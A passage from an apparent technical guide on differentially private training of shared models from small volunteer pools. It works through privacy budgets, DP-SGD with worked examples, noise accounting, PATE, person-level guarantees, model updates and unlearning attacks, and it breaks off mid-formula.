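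A yes-or-no secret has no such advantage. *SoK* (2026), a study of attacks on synthetic tables of personal data, gives the example of randomised response, in which a person answers a sensitive question truthfully with some fixed probability and otherwise lies. The study notes that an ε of about 2.2 is enough to reveal the true answer 90 per cent of the time. An ε that protects Ana's phone number may therefore do very little to hide whether she has diabetes.

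Kulynych and colleagues show that the same trade-off curve covers all these cases. They treat the attacker's chance of success without the model as a false-positive rate. The highest true-positive rate on the curve at that point is the limit on the attacker's chance of success with the model. With bell-curve noise at ε = 8 and δ = 0.00001, this method lowers the limit for the number plate from 30 per cent to about 2 per cent.

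They also apply their method to the state-level 2020 US Census data, which the Census Bureau released with ε = 10.6. In the worst case, an attacker's chance of learning a personal attribute could rise by more than 99 percentage points under a standard analysis, but by at most 52 under theirs. For a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000, the rise is less than 0.001 points.

Reconstruction experiments mostly agree with the theory. Hayes and colleagues tested image classifiers against an attacker who knew every training image except the target and saw each noisy gradient, which is more than someone with only the finished model would know. The attack began to work well at an ε between 100 and 1,000 for small pictures of handwritten digits, and between 1,000 and 10,000 for colour photographs. However, that attacker knew almost nothing about the target image in advance. In other tests, the attacker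 had ten candidates to choose from. The best attack in that setting came very close to the theoretical limit, so the limit there overstates the risk by little, if at all.

They also found that ε alone doesn't determine the risk of reconstruction. They kept ε at 4 and the number of training steps at 100, and varied how much of the data each step used. With ten candidates, the attacker's chance of success was at most about 20 per cent when each step used 1 per cent of the data, and about 35 per cent when each step used nearly all of it. Training on a small pool tends to use a large share of the data at each step, so volunteers in small pools may get less protection from the same ε.

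The complexity of the data also matters. In *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy*, Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli (2026) measure privacy with a different number, ρ (rho), which also grows as the guarantee weakens. They prove that if the attacker's prior knowledge is vague enough, accurate reconstruction is impossible when ρ is much smaller than the number of independent values in the record. For a simple linear model, they also describe an attack that succeeds once ρ is much larger than that number.

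Each recording in the phone study had 43 values. If the values were independent, reconstructing a recording would become feasible at a ρ of very roughly 43, or an ε of almost 90 at δ = 0.00001. The real threshold is probably lower, because the values summarize a single stretch of walking and are closely related. A photograph has thousands of pixels, so sensor data are likely to be easier to reconstruct than photographs at the same ε.

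All these limits depend on what the attacker already knows and on what counts as success. *ATTAXONOMY* (2024), which relates differential privacy to practical attacks, therefore cautions that a reconstruction limit may mean little on its own. A curator can make a product look safer by assuming an attacker who knows little. Kulynych and colleagues acknowledge that their method is open to this abuse, and they want curators to justify the starting chance they use.

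Failed attacks are even weaker evidence. In *SoK*'s experiments, reconstruction stopped improving at a fairly low ε, while membership inference against two of the methods kept improving up to an ε of 1,000. *SoK* describes the ceiling on reconstruction as "measured, not promised", because the formal guarantee is almost empty at such high values of ε.

Whether a large ε is acceptable therefore depends on what the volunteers want to hide. If everyone knows who took part and the secrets are long and hard to guess, as with phone numbers in dictated messages, a fairly large ε can still offer real protection. The clinic's patients need a small ε because they want to hide that they took part at all.

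### What the promise leaves out

Differential privacy doesn't hide facts about the whole population, such as the dosing model's link between a blood pattern and a poor response to a drug, even when they apply to a volunteer. Dwork's example is Mary, a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a study finds that smoking causes cancer. The finding harms her, though it may also help her by persuading her to quit. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, don't count this as a leak of her information, since the study would have reached the same conclusion without her data.

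Ana's guarantee also doesn't cover what other people's data reveal about her. Her sister's genome reveals a lot about her own, and a friend's dictated message may contain her address. Both would remain in the training set if Ana's data were removed. If only one relative or friend takes part, that person's own guarantee limits what the model can reveal about Ana. This limit weakens as more of them take part.

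The participation argument still holds here, because Ana's own decision to join changes little if the others' data are included either way. But the attacker's beliefs can go higher than those in the table, which were calculated as if her data and her decision to join were unrelated to anyone else's. If she and her sister would only have volunteered together, evidence that one of them joined is also evidence that the other did, and the attacker's odds can grow by a factor of up to e^(2ε) instead of e^ε.

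In general, the factor for a group of k people is e^(kε), by the same step-by-step argument that gave 2ε for replacing one person. This leaves little protection for a secret that many volunteers share. Suppose 34 employees of one company volunteer their dictated messages, and all of them mention a merger that hasn't been announced. Even at an ε of 0.1, the factor for the whole group is about 30, and at an ε of 1 it is more than 500 trillion. The training procedure has no way to separate the merger from other patterns in the volunteers' data, and a model has to learn patterns that volunteers share in order to do tasks such as recognising walking.

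## How is a shared model trained with differential privacy?

The standard method is still DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), which Abadi, McMahan and colleagues presented in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016). It limits each record's influence on every gradient step and adds noise to that step. Adding noise only to the finished parameters would require knowing how far one record could have moved them over hundreds of steps. Nobody has a useful limit on that for a neural network, and enough noise for the worst case would ruin the model. Influence is easier to control within each step. Abadi and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the training procedure and has the model's parameters, partly because people store models on phones.

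### One step of DP-SGD

A "contribution" here is the gradient from one record, though a curator can also treat everything one volunteer gave as a single contribution. Each step runs as follows:

1. The curator draws a random batch, including each record independently with the same probability q.
2. The training program computes a separate gradient for each record in the batch.
3. It clips each gradient. A gradient's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. If the length exceeds a limit C, the program multiplies the whole list by C / length. It leaves shorter gradients alone.
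4. It adds up the clipped gradients.
5. It adds a separate draw of Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to each number in the sum. The noise has a standard deviation of σ × C, where σ (sigma) is the noise multiplier.
6. It divides the result by the expected batch size and updates the parameters in the usual way.

For example, a model has two parameters, and its training uses a gradient length limit of 1 and a noise multiplier of 1. Three records have the gradients (3, 4), (0.3, 0.4) and (−0.6, 0), with lengths 5, 0.5 and 0.6. The first is five times the limit, so it is scaled down to (0.6, 0.8), and the others don't change. The sum is (0.3, 1.2). If the random noise is (0.9, −0.6), the noisy sum is (1.2, 0.6) and the average is (0.4, 0.2). With a learning rate of 0.05, the first parameter falls by 0.02 and the second by 0.01.

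Without noise, the average would have been (0.1, 0.4), so the noise has badly distorted this step. With 300 records in the same proportions and the same noise, the average would be (0.103, 0.398), which is very close to the average without noise. The amount of noise in the sum doesn't depend on the batch size, so it distorts the average much less in a large batch.

Clipping also distorts the step. The original gradients average (0.9, 1.47), and nearly all of that comes from the first record. Long gradients tend to come from records that the model gets badly wrong, so clipping mostly reduces the influence of unusual records.

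Clipping has to come before the noise because it determines how much noise the curator needs. Removing the first record from the example changes the clipped sum by (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length 1, and no record can change it by more. Without clipping, the same removal would change the sum by 5, and some other record might change it by 500, so no fixed amount of noise would be enough. Clipping the noisy sum instead wouldn't help, since the result would still point in the direction of the enormous gradient.

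Ordinary training often uses clipping too, to keep training stable, but clipping the average gradient is usually enough for that. It protects privacy poorly, because one enormous gradient could reverse the average, which changes it by up to 2 if its maximum length is 1. If the program instead clips each gradient to the same length before averaging, one record can move the average of a batch of 300 by only 1/300.

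A clipping limit that is too low can make the average clipped gradient point in the wrong direction, while a high limit requires more noise. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting the limit to the median length of the unclipped gradients over the course of training. That median depends on the volunteers' data, so a careful curator would estimate it from public data or include the privacy loss from computing it in the total.

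### Adding up the loss

If a step uses every record, its privacy depends only on the noise multiplier, σ. One record changes the sum by at most C, and the noise has a standard deviation of σC. So μ, the distance in standard deviations between the two bell curves that an attacker has to tell apart, is 1/σ.

Over many steps, the losses add up, but more slowly than the number of steps. Put the noisy sums from T steps end to end to make one long list. A record changes each sum by at most C, so by Pythagoras's theorem it changes the whole list by at most C√T. This gives:

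μ = √T / σ

Each gradient depends on the current parameters and therefore on the noisy sums from earlier steps. Pillutla and colleagues show that this dependence doesn't weaken the guarantee when the noise is Gaussian.

To turn a target ε into a noise multiplier, the curator chooses δ, finds the μ that corresponds to that ε and δ, and solves for σ. With δ = 0.00001 and every record in every step, the required multipliers are:

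| Target ε | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 118 |
| 2 | 20 | 63 |
| 8 | 6 | 19 |

The phone model's noise multiplier is 118, but averaging over its roughly 4,200 training recordings reduces the noise in each parameter's gradient to a standard deviation of 2.8 per cent of the clipping limit. This is enough to hide a single recording, but hiding everything one volunteer gave takes considerably more noise.

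The privacy calculation assumes that the attacker sees every noisy sum. A device that downloads the shared model receives only the final parameters, so the real protection may be stronger than calculated.

Random batches reduce the loss from each step. Suppose that a step would be ε-differentially private for the records in its batch, and that Ana's record has probability q of being in it. With probability 1 − q the record is absent and can't affect the result. Otherwise, it can multiply the chance of an outcome by at most e^ε. The overall factor is therefore at most:

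1 − q + q × e^ε

If q is 1 per cent, a step with an ε of 1 has an effective ε of about 0.017, while a step with an ε of 8 has an effective ε of about 3.4. Sampling therefore helps most when each step is already fairly private. It helps only if the curator keeps the batches secret.

No simple formula gives the exact total for many sampled steps, so curators use a program called a privacy accountant. For any output, the privacy loss is the logarithm of how many times more likely that output is with the record than without it. Abadi and colleagues' accountant computes certain averages of this loss, called moments, at each step. It adds their logarithms over all steps and converts the totals into an ε for the chosen δ.

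"Deep Learning with Differential Privacy" gives an example with a noise multiplier of 4, batches containing 1 per cent of the data and δ = 0.00001. After 10,000 steps, the best earlier method gave an ε of 9.34, and the new method gave 1.26. After 40,000 steps, they gave 24.22 and 2.55. Both methods analysed the same training, so the volunteers' actual protection was the same, but the new method proved a stronger guarantee. Four times as many steps roughly doubled the new method's ε, in line with the square-root rule.

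Newer accountants track the whole distribution of the privacy loss numerically (Ullah, Aketi and colleagues, 2026, *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping*). The software tries different noise multipliers until the computed ε meets the target. The curator can do this before training starts, because the calculation needs only δ, the sampling probability and the number of steps. Abadi and colleagues fixed the number of steps and the privacy parameters in advance, because choosing them during training can undermine the guarantee.

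Sampling saves a lot of computation but does little to reduce the noise needed for a given ε. A batch of 1 per cent of the data has a sum about a hundredth as large as the full dataset's, so a multiplier of 4 adds as much noise to the batch's average as a multiplier of 400 would add to the full dataset's. By the square-root rule, 10,000 full-data steps with a multiplier of 400 give a μ of 0.25 and an ε of about 0.93. That is close to the 1.26 for sampled batches, and part of the difference arises because the 2016 method overestimates ε.

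Pillutla and colleagues conclude that with unlimited computing power, curators would use the whole dataset at every step. Abadi and colleagues had found that much smaller batches worked best, with a batch size of roughly the square root of the number of records. However, they kept the noise multiplier fixed as they varied the batch size, so runs with larger batches used up their ε in fewer steps.

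A small pool is one of the few cases where using all the data at every training step is computationally practical. Doing so also avoids a common mistake, in which the software shuffles the records but the curator reports the ε calculated for independent random draws.

### Noise that partly cancels

Noise added at one step stays in the model because the finished parameters depend on the total of all the noisy gradients. The error in that total therefore matters most. With independent noise, the total noise after 100 steps has 10 times the standard deviation of a single step's noise.

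The curator can reduce this by cancelling part of the noise later. In the simplest scheme, each step adds a fresh draw z and subtracts a fraction λ (lambda) of the previous step's draw:

noise at step t = z(t) − λ × z(t − 1)

If λ is 0.9, the total includes all of the last draw but only a tenth of each earlier one. If each draw has a variance (squared standard deviation) of 1, the total after 100 steps has a variance of 1 + 99 × 0.01 = 1.99, compared with 100 for independent noise.

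The cancellation weakens privacy. An attacker who adds 0.9 times the first noisy gradient to the second removes the first noise draw completely and sees the first gradient again behind fresh noise. Repeating this exposes the first gradient again and again, with weights of 0.9, 0.81 and so on. The squares of all the weights, starting with 1, add up to about 5.3, so the fresh draws need 5.3 times the variance to give the same guarantee. The total noise then has a variance of about 10.5 and a standard deviation of 3.2, still much lower than 10. This calculation assumes that training uses each record only once.

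In a 40-step example from Pillutla and colleagues, a more refined pattern of cancellation raised the typical error in a single gradient from 1.10 to 1.70 but lowered the typical error in the running total from 6.02 to 2.34.

Correlated noise is most useful when the curator goes through the data a few times in small batches, or can't draw batches at random, for example because phones may be able to take part in training only while charging and on Wi-Fi. In an image-classification test that Pillutla and colleagues reproduce, correlated noise without random sampling gave more accurate models than independent noise with random sampling once ε reached about 3. When both methods used random sampling, correlated noise did better at every ε shown. Google has used correlated noise to train language models for its Gboard keyboard.

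Kalinin, McKenna and colleagues (2026), in *DP-λCGD*, tested the one-step scheme above. In ten passes over a set of small photographs, with batches of 128, it beat ordinary DP-SGD at every ε they tried, down to 0.25. Their program recreates the previous noise from the saved state of the random-number generator, so it needs almost no extra memory, and it added less than 2 per cent to the running time for larger models. Kalinin and Andersson (2025), in *Learning Rate Scheduling with Matrix Factorization for Private Training*, improved accuracy further by matching the cancellation to the shrinking learning rate that training often uses.

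The benefit of correlated noise almost disappears when every step uses all the data. Kalinin and colleagues prove that the best λ is then zero by the usual measures of error. Varying the amount of noise from step to step instead can lower the average error over training by about 6 per cent, but it puts more noise into the late steps, which is likely to hurt the finished model. Pillutla and colleagues also expect little or no gain from correlated noise with large batches, many passes and a μ of 1 or less.

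A curator who trains the phone model on all the recordings at every step therefore has no reason to use anything but independent noise. Correlated noise makes more sense for fine-tuning a language model in a few passes over volunteers' messages.

### The computing cost

Ordinary training computes one gradient for the whole batch's error rather than one for each record, which is faster and takes much less memory. DP-SGD needs the length of each record's gradient before it can add the gradients up, and the simplest way to get those lengths is to store every gradient.

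For the phone model, this is easy because a full batch is 4,200 lists of 6,406 numbers, or about 108 megabytes at four bytes per number. For a language model with a billion parameters, a batch of 1,000 texts would take 4 terabytes.

Ullah and colleagues describe how newer software avoids storing each record's gradient. A first pass computes only the gradients' lengths. If a record's gradient is longer than C, the program multiplies that record's error by C / length, which shrinks the gradient by the same factor. A second pass then computes the gradient of the total error in the usual way.

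The gradient lengths take little computation because each weight's gradient is an input multiplied by an error term. In the phone model's first layer, 43 inputs and 128 error terms produce 5,504 weight gradients. The length of the vector containing all these gradients is the length of the input vector times the length of the error vector.

Text is harder because each record contains many tokens and their gradients overlap. One common method, ghost clipping, compares every token with every other, so its memory use grows with the square of the text's length. Ullah and colleagues instead estimate the gradient lengths from random projections, so memory use grows only in proportion to the text's length. An estimate can be too low and let a record exceed the limit, so their privacy analysis accounts for this by requiring slightly more noise. In tests on a model with about a billion parameters,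 their method used up to 40 per cent less memory and was about as accurate as exact clipping.

Other software trains models privately at close to normal speed. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FlashDP*, trained a 13-billion-parameter language model on four A100 graphics processors at 90 per cent of the speed of non-private training. Their program clips each layer's gradient separately, a variant that Abadi and colleagues also allowed. *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping* (2026) found that clipping each record's gradient took about 1.3 times as long as clipping the average, in a test on an image model without privacy noise. Slower training is therefore a weak reason for not protecting a small pool, especially if the model is also small.

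### Letting separate models vote

PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles) needs no clipping and no gradients for single records. It works as follows, according to *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian* (2025):

1. The curator divides the private data into groups, with all of each person's data in one group.
2. The curator trains an ordinary model, called a teacher, on each group.
3. Each teacher votes on the label for a public example that has none.
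4. The curator adds noise to the vote counts and takes the label with the highest count.
5. The curator repeats this for other public examples, trains a new model, called the student, on the results, and releases only the student.

Suppose the curator trains a separate teacher on each of the 34 volunteers' data. For one public recording, 28 teachers vote for walking, four for climbing stairs and two for descending them. Ana's data can affect only one of these votes, however many recordings she gave, so the guarantee covers all her data. The only privacy loss comes from the labels. Training the student on them is post-processing, so it can take any number of passes without adding to that loss.

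PATE needs many teachers, however. If Ana's teacher changes its vote, one count falls by 1 and another rises by 1, a change with a length of √2. For k labels, the square-root rule gives:

μ = √(2k) / σ

With δ = 0.00001, labelling 100 recordings at ε = 8 requires adding noise with a standard deviation of about 8.5 votes to each count. This noise would almost never change the result of a unanimous vote of 34, but it would often change the result of a 20 to 14 vote. At ε = 1, the standard deviation would be about 53 votes, more than the number of teachers.

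These are worst-case figures, and more precise accounting assigns a smaller privacy loss to examples on which the teachers agree. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal describe a version called confident aggregation, which achieves similar student accuracy with a smaller ε than the original method. They also describe versions that give more influence to people who accept weaker protection, which could suit volunteers who want different levels of privacy.

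Even so, 34 volunteers are probably too few for PATE. Each teacher would learn from one person's 150 or so recordings and might do badly on anyone else's walk. Combining several people's data would make better teachers but leave fewer votes, so the noise would affect the result more. PATE is better suited to at least several hundred people, with enough data from each person or small group to train a reasonable model.

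PATE may do better than DP-SGD in those conditions. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) cites work that found PATE more accurate at the same ε. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025) cites a comparison in which a PATE-based method for generating synthetic data often did better when the curator could divide the sensitive data effectively.

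The curator also needs unlabelled public examples that resemble the private data. Staff could record themselves for data on ordinary walking, but they would then know the labels and have less need of teachers. There may be no suitable public examples for the movements of a clinic's patients or for private messages.

Some versions generate the examples instead. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) describes PATE-GAN, in which the curator trains a generator alongside the student, and the student can learn from the generator's output. *TabPATE* (2026), which is designed for tabular data, can create artificial records by drawing each column's value at random from its known range. This uses no privacy budget until the teachers vote on the records. A curator could do the same with the phone model's 43 inputs, but few random combinations would resemble data from a person walking.

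## Does the promise cover one record, one person and later versions of the model?

Suppose Ana gave 150 recordings of herself walking, all showing the same limp. Under a record-level guarantee, the curator would be about as likely to get the same shared model if any one recording were missing, so nobody can learn much about a particular walk. But the other 149 recordings would still be in the training data, and what the model learns from the limp can reveal that Ana took part. A person-level guarantee, which papers usually call "user-level", compares training on all of Ana's recordings with training on none of them.

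*How to DP-fy Your Data* gives the example of a bank customer who mentions the same account number in many conversations with an automated assistant. A record-level guarantee may not stop the model from memorising that number. The attacks in *User Inference Attacks on LLMs* could detect whether a person's data had been used in training from only a few samples of their writing, which didn't have to be the ones used in training. People with unusual data and people who had contributed a lot were the easiest to detect.

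### Converting a record-level guarantee

A record-level guarantee implies a weaker person-level one. The rule for groups of people also applies to groups of records, so ε becomes kε for someone who gave k recordings. For someone who gave 150 recordings, a record-level ε of 0.1 becomes a person-level ε of 15, and the factor e^ε rises from 1.1 to about 3.3 million.

δ grows even faster, because each further recording multiplies the δ built up so far by e^ε and then adds another δ. Ghazi, Manurangsi and colleagues (2023), in *User-Level Differential Privacy With Few Examples Per User*, give the total:

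δ for k records = δ × (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

For 150 recordings and an ε of 0.1, this conversion multiplies δ by about 31 million. A record-level δ of 0.00001 becomes 311. Since no probability can exceed 1, the converted guarantee provides no assurance of privacy.

We can calculate the phone model's privacy loss more exactly if every step uses all the recordings. In the worst case, the gradients from Ana's 150 recordings all point the same way, and removing her changes each sum by 150 times as much as removing one recording. The distance μ between the attacker's two bell curves then rises from 0.033 to 4.9. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, an attacker could detect a single recording at most 1.1 per cent of the time, but might detect Ana 99.5 per cent of the time. Her ε is about 32 at a δ of 0.00001. The simple rule's figure of 15 is lower only because the δ that goes with it is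 meaningless.

Ana's real gradients would partly cancel out. Ghazi and colleagues prove that if each person's records are independent draws from the same population, the privacy loss typically grows roughly with the square root of the number of records. But one person's walks are not independent, because they share the gait that identifies that person. The guarantee also depends on first checking that the data are not an exceptional case, which takes far too much computing for a real model.

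### Limiting how much each person gives

The curator can reduce the problem by keeping at most k records from each person. A low limit wastes data, while a high one requires enough noise to hide the heaviest contributors, even if most people gave very few records.

Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy*, tested many limits on the number of records each person contributes, for training that samples individual records. Setting the limit to the median number of records per person worked well at every privacy level and computing budget they tried. The curator can estimate this median well with a differentially private algorithm.

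Medical datasets often hold many more records for some people than for others. Kaiser, Eigenmann and colleagues, in *User-Level Differential Privacy in Medical Machine Learning*, used 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 people, who had between 1 and 92 each. They adjusted the training to the number of X-rays each person had, rather than relying on a single limit. One version sampled a heavy contributor's X-rays less often. The other set a lower clipping limit for each of them, so if someone had ten X-rays, the limit for each was about a tenth of the usual one.

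At a person-level ε of 8, both versions classified X-rays about as accurately as training with only record-level protection. A simple limit did worse the higher it was set, because it gave every X-ray the small share of ε needed for the people who contributed the most. However, the new method treats the number of X-rays per person as public. Kaiser and colleagues consider this acceptable in most cases, but in a hospital that number may be a clue to how ill someone is.

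### Sampling records or sampling people

Once there is a limit on records per person, the curator can run DP-SGD as before, drawing and clipping individual records, and then calculate the ε for each person. With the simple conversion, this ε can grow exponentially with the limit. Charles and colleagues' accountant instead calculates ε from how many of a person's records are likely to land in the same batch. If Ana has ten records and each has a 1 per cent chance of selection, about 90 per cent of batches contain none of them, and only about 1 in 10,000 contains more than two. The resulting ε grows almost in proportion to the limit. It is also exact, meaning that no smaller ε would be correct for every possible dataset.

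The alternative is to sample people:

1. The curator draws a random group of people.
2. For each person drawn, the training program picks up to k records and averages their gradients.
3. It clips each person's average gradient to the limit C.
4. It adds up the clipped averages and finishes the step as in ordinary DP-SGD, but divides by the expected number of people.

Each person now counts as a single contribution, so the ordinary accountant gives a person-level ε directly.

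Averaging before clipping can greatly reduce the noise needed. If Ana's 100 gradients each have a length of 1 and point in unrelated directions, their average has a length of only about 0.1. The curator can then lower C to 0.1 and add a tenth of the noise. If the gradients all point the same way, their average has a length of 1, so averaging doesn't reduce the noise. Charles and colleagues conjecture that sampling records needs no more noise in that case, and they prove a weaker version.

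For the phone model, clipping each person's average gradient is better. When every step uses all the data and everyone gave the same number of recordings, the two methods have the same noise multiplier relative to one person's greatest possible influence. The average of several gradients can't be longer than the longest of them, so clipping averages never requires more noise.

Hiding all of one person's recordings still requires far more noise than hiding a single recording. At an ε of 1 over 1,000 steps, the noise in each parameter's average gradient has a standard deviation of 118/34, or 3.5, times the clipping limit, compared with 2.8 per cent of the limit for record-level protection.

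### Tests on language models

In *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches on GPT-2, a language model with 125 million parameters. One dataset contained 240,173 emails from the energy company Enron, and the privacy unit was the sender. The median sender wrote two emails and the busiest wrote 5,049. The other dataset contained 9,600 records from book summaries, and the unit was all the records about one book.

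The table gives the model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing between at each point, so lower is better.

| ε | Emails, sampling records | Emails, sampling people | Books, sampling records | Books, sampling whole books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.28 | 35.08 | 27.50 | 27.43 |
| 1 | 33.50 | 33.36 | 27.41 | 27.29 |
| 3 | 31.01 | 30.98 | 27.17 | 27.15 |
| 8 | 28.51 | 28.32 | 27.00 | 27.02 |

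Sampling whole units usually gave better results, but by so little that other choices mattered as much. In a separate test at ε = 8, sampling records gave a perplexity of 28.23 on the emails when the researchers kept each sender's ten longest, which is better than both figures in the table. With random selection at ε = 1, keeping five emails per sender gave 34.26, compared with 35.67 for two and 35.23 for ten. Sampling people worked best when the program joined all of a person's text together and took random chunks from it, which made the training material more varied. Sampling people made each step only 6 to 9 per cent slower than ordinary training.

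Charles and colleagues ran a larger comparison in which both methods computed the same number of gradients per step. They fine-tuned a model with 350 million parameters on two datasets: about 136 million posts by 342,477 users of the programming site Stack Overflow, and 708,241 news articles from 8,759 websites, treating each website as a person. On Stack Overflow, sampling people did at least as well as the other method in every setting, with the largest gains when ε was small and the computing budget was large. It also did better in many of the news settings. Both methods always did better than the model without fine-tuning.

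The evidence on strong privacy is less clear for the news data. The paper reports that sampling people did especially well there when ε was small, meaning privacy was strong. A later summary, *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* (Ganesh and Charles, 2025), lists strong privacy among the exceptions where sampling people did not do better. In both accounts, sampling people needs enough computing to show its advantage.

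These datasets are much larger than a typical volunteer pool, and the privacy calculation for the news data assumed ten times as many websites as there were. When Charles and colleagues varied that assumed number, additional people helped more when sampling records, and additional computing helped more when sampling people. A curator with few volunteers and a good server should therefore probably sample people. The researchers also found it best to include more people in each step, up to 512 in one test, before using more than one record from each. With only 34 volunteers, the curator can include everyone and use the remaining computing for more records per person.

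Recruiting more people helps more than collecting more records from each person. In *Learning with User-Level Privacy*, Levy, Sun and colleagues (2021) prove that, for several learning problems, the extra error due to privacy shrinks in proportion to the number of people but only with the square root of the number of records per person. Four times as many volunteers would cut this error to about a quarter, while four times as many records from each would cut it to about half. The gain from extra records also depends on people having similar data. Chua and colleagues checked a related method that adds less noise when people's gradients are close together. It required gradients within about a tenth of the clipping limit of each other, but they were about a full clipping limit apart.

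### Messages that concern several people

An email in which Ana asks Bob how his surgery went concerns both of them, but Chua and colleagues treated each email as its sender's data alone. They removed forwarded emails, which contain other people's text and would have complicated the privacy calculation.

In *It's My Data Too*, Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025) instead credit each message to its sender and all its recipients. The same message then counts towards several people, so the curator can no longer average and clip each person's gradients separately. The curator first selects a set of messages in which nobody appears more than k times, then samples individual messages from that set and calculates a person-level ε.

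Finding the largest such set is computationally very hard, but a simple rule comes close. The program goes through the messages, starting with those involving the fewest people, and keeps each one unless somebody in it has already reached the limit. The researchers tested this on 1.7 million abstracts of scientific papers, each credited to all its authors. With a limit of two abstracts per author, the rule kept 370,019, compared with 374,663 in the largest possible selection. For much larger datasets, *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (Cohen-Addad, Epasto and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that many computers can run in parallel.

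The main drawback is that any selection must discard a lot of data, in this case nearly four-fifths of the abstracts. The rule mostly dropped papers with many authors, which turned out to be more useful for training. Training on a random set of the same size, with the same noise, gave a noticeably better model. The difference was at least as large as the effect of dividing ε by 1.4. Applied to volunteers' messages, the rule would tend to drop group chats first.

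The guarantee is also narrower than the person-level one described so far. It hides the content of every message Bob sent or received, but it treats the list of who wrote to whom as fixed, so it doesn't formally hide that someone took part. A stronger definition compares the dataset with one without Bob and all his messages, but the known algorithms for it are too slow to train even a modest model. Ganesh and colleagues think a practical attack exploiting this gap is quite unlikely, because their program selects messages without looking at the content. That may reassure people whose secrets are in their messages, but a patient who wants to hide having volunteered would be relying on the researchers' judgement.

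All these methods assume that the curator knows which records concern which people. *How to DP-fy Your Data* points out that real datasets essentially never have perfect labels for this. Some common privacy measures, such as Apple's changing identifiers, make it harder to link records to people. A curator who can't tell which recordings concern the same person can't average that person's gradients. Each device could instead limit how many recordings it uploads in total, which would be enough to sample individual records and still have a person-level ε.

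### Successive versions of the model

Curators usually update their models, and each new version trained on Ana's data gives an attacker more evidence about her. *Plume* (2022) uses the basic rule for repeated calculations on the same person's data, under which r calculations, each with parameters ε and δ, have a combined guarantee of rε and rδ. Twelve monthly versions, each at ε = 1, would have a combined ε of 12.

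For Gaussian noise, the curator can get a lower total ε by treating the twelve training runs as one long run. By the square-root rule, μ grows by a factor of √12, about 3.5, and the total ε is about 4 at the original δ of 0.00001. To keep the total at 1, the curator must add about 3.5 times as much noise to each version. The curator must therefore either decide before the first release how many versions to train, or stop using a volunteer's data once that person's total reaches the promised limit.

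Another option is to use each person's data in only one version. The second version can start from the first one's parameters and train only on new volunteers' data. For the original volunteers this is post-processing, so their ε doesn't grow. But each version is then trained on fewer people's data.

Some guarantees use a smaller unit, such as everything one person gave in a single month. The stated ε stays the same however long a person takes part, but it covers only one month of data. After a year, Ana's total under the basic rule is up to 12 times that ε. *How to DP-fy Your Data* recommends protecting the whole person wherever possible.

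### When a volunteer withdraws

If Ana withdraws, the curator can delete her recordings and train a new model without them. The curator can't recall copies of the old model, so retraining protects her only against people who never had the old one.

Retraining without Ana's record can also reveal that record to people who have both versions of the model. Suppose the model is the volunteers' average walking speed. The average for 34 people is 1.300 metres per second, and after Ana leaves, the average for the other 33 is 1.315. Neither average alone reveals Ana's speed, but anyone with both can calculate it exactly, as 34 × 1.300 − 33 × 1.315 = 0.805 metres per second. *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (2022) raises the same concern about machine-learning models, where even a perfect deletion can harm the privacy of the deleted record.

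*When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020) tested an attack on unlearning, which means removing a record's influence from a trained model by retraining or a faster method. The attack compared the original and new models' outputs for a record to infer whether the record was in the original training data. On five real datasets, it often beat ordinary membership inference, and its advantage was greatest on models that overfit very little, which are normally the hardest to attack. It also worked when several records were deleted together and when the curator added new records at the same time, so processing withdrawals in batches is not a reliable defence.

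*A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes deletion inference, which identifies a deleted record, from deletion reconstruction, which recovers information about it, such as its label. Another survey, *Machine Unlearning* (2024), objects that attackers often can't get both versions of the model. The objection is fair for models that stay on a company's server, but in the two-stage design every device downloads both versions.

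A person-level guarantee limits these comparisons. Suppose an attacker with both versions wants to know whether Ana ever took part. The second version doesn't use her data, so it adds nothing to what the first revealed about her, and the first version's ε still applies. If the attacker already knows she took part in the first version and wants to know whether she left, the second version's ε sets the limit. At ε = 1, an attacker who starts at even odds can become at most 73 per cent sure in either case. A record-level guarantee is again weaker, because Ana's withdrawal removes 150 recordings at once.

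These limits hold only if the curator draws fresh noise for the second version and times releases independently of withdrawals. If the program reuses the same random numbers, an attacker can subtract one version from the other and cancel much of the noise. If a new version appears a week after each departure, people can tell from the release date that someone left, and a colleague who knows that Ana was unhappy may guess that it was her. Retraining on a fixed schedule avoids this.

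Retraining also weakens the privacy guarantee for the volunteers who stay. If five people leave at different times and the curator retrains after each departure, everyone who stays has contributed to six versions. At ε = 1 per version, their total ε rises to about 2.7. Ana gains little from retraining if the first version's ε was small, because the curator was already about as likely to get that model without her data. If ε was large, she has a stronger reason to want her data out of the next version, but copies of the first version remain the greater risk to her.

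## How much accuracy does the protection cost?

The noise needed to hide one volunteer's influence stays the same however many people take part, so its effect on the average gradient shrinks as the pool grows. With a thousand times as many people, the average contains a thousandth of the noise at the same ε. Designs that rely on a small group of volunteers are therefore among those that lose the most accuracy to differentially private training.

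### From 34 volunteers to 34,000

Take the phone model, with 6,406 parameters and 34 volunteers. The curator clips each volunteer's average gradient to a length of 1, uses everyone in each of 100 steps, and wants a person-level ε of 8 with δ = 0.001. A common conversion rule, which *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* gives in general form, links the noise multiplier σ to ε after T such steps:

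ε = T / (2σ²) + √(2T × ln(1/δ)) / σ

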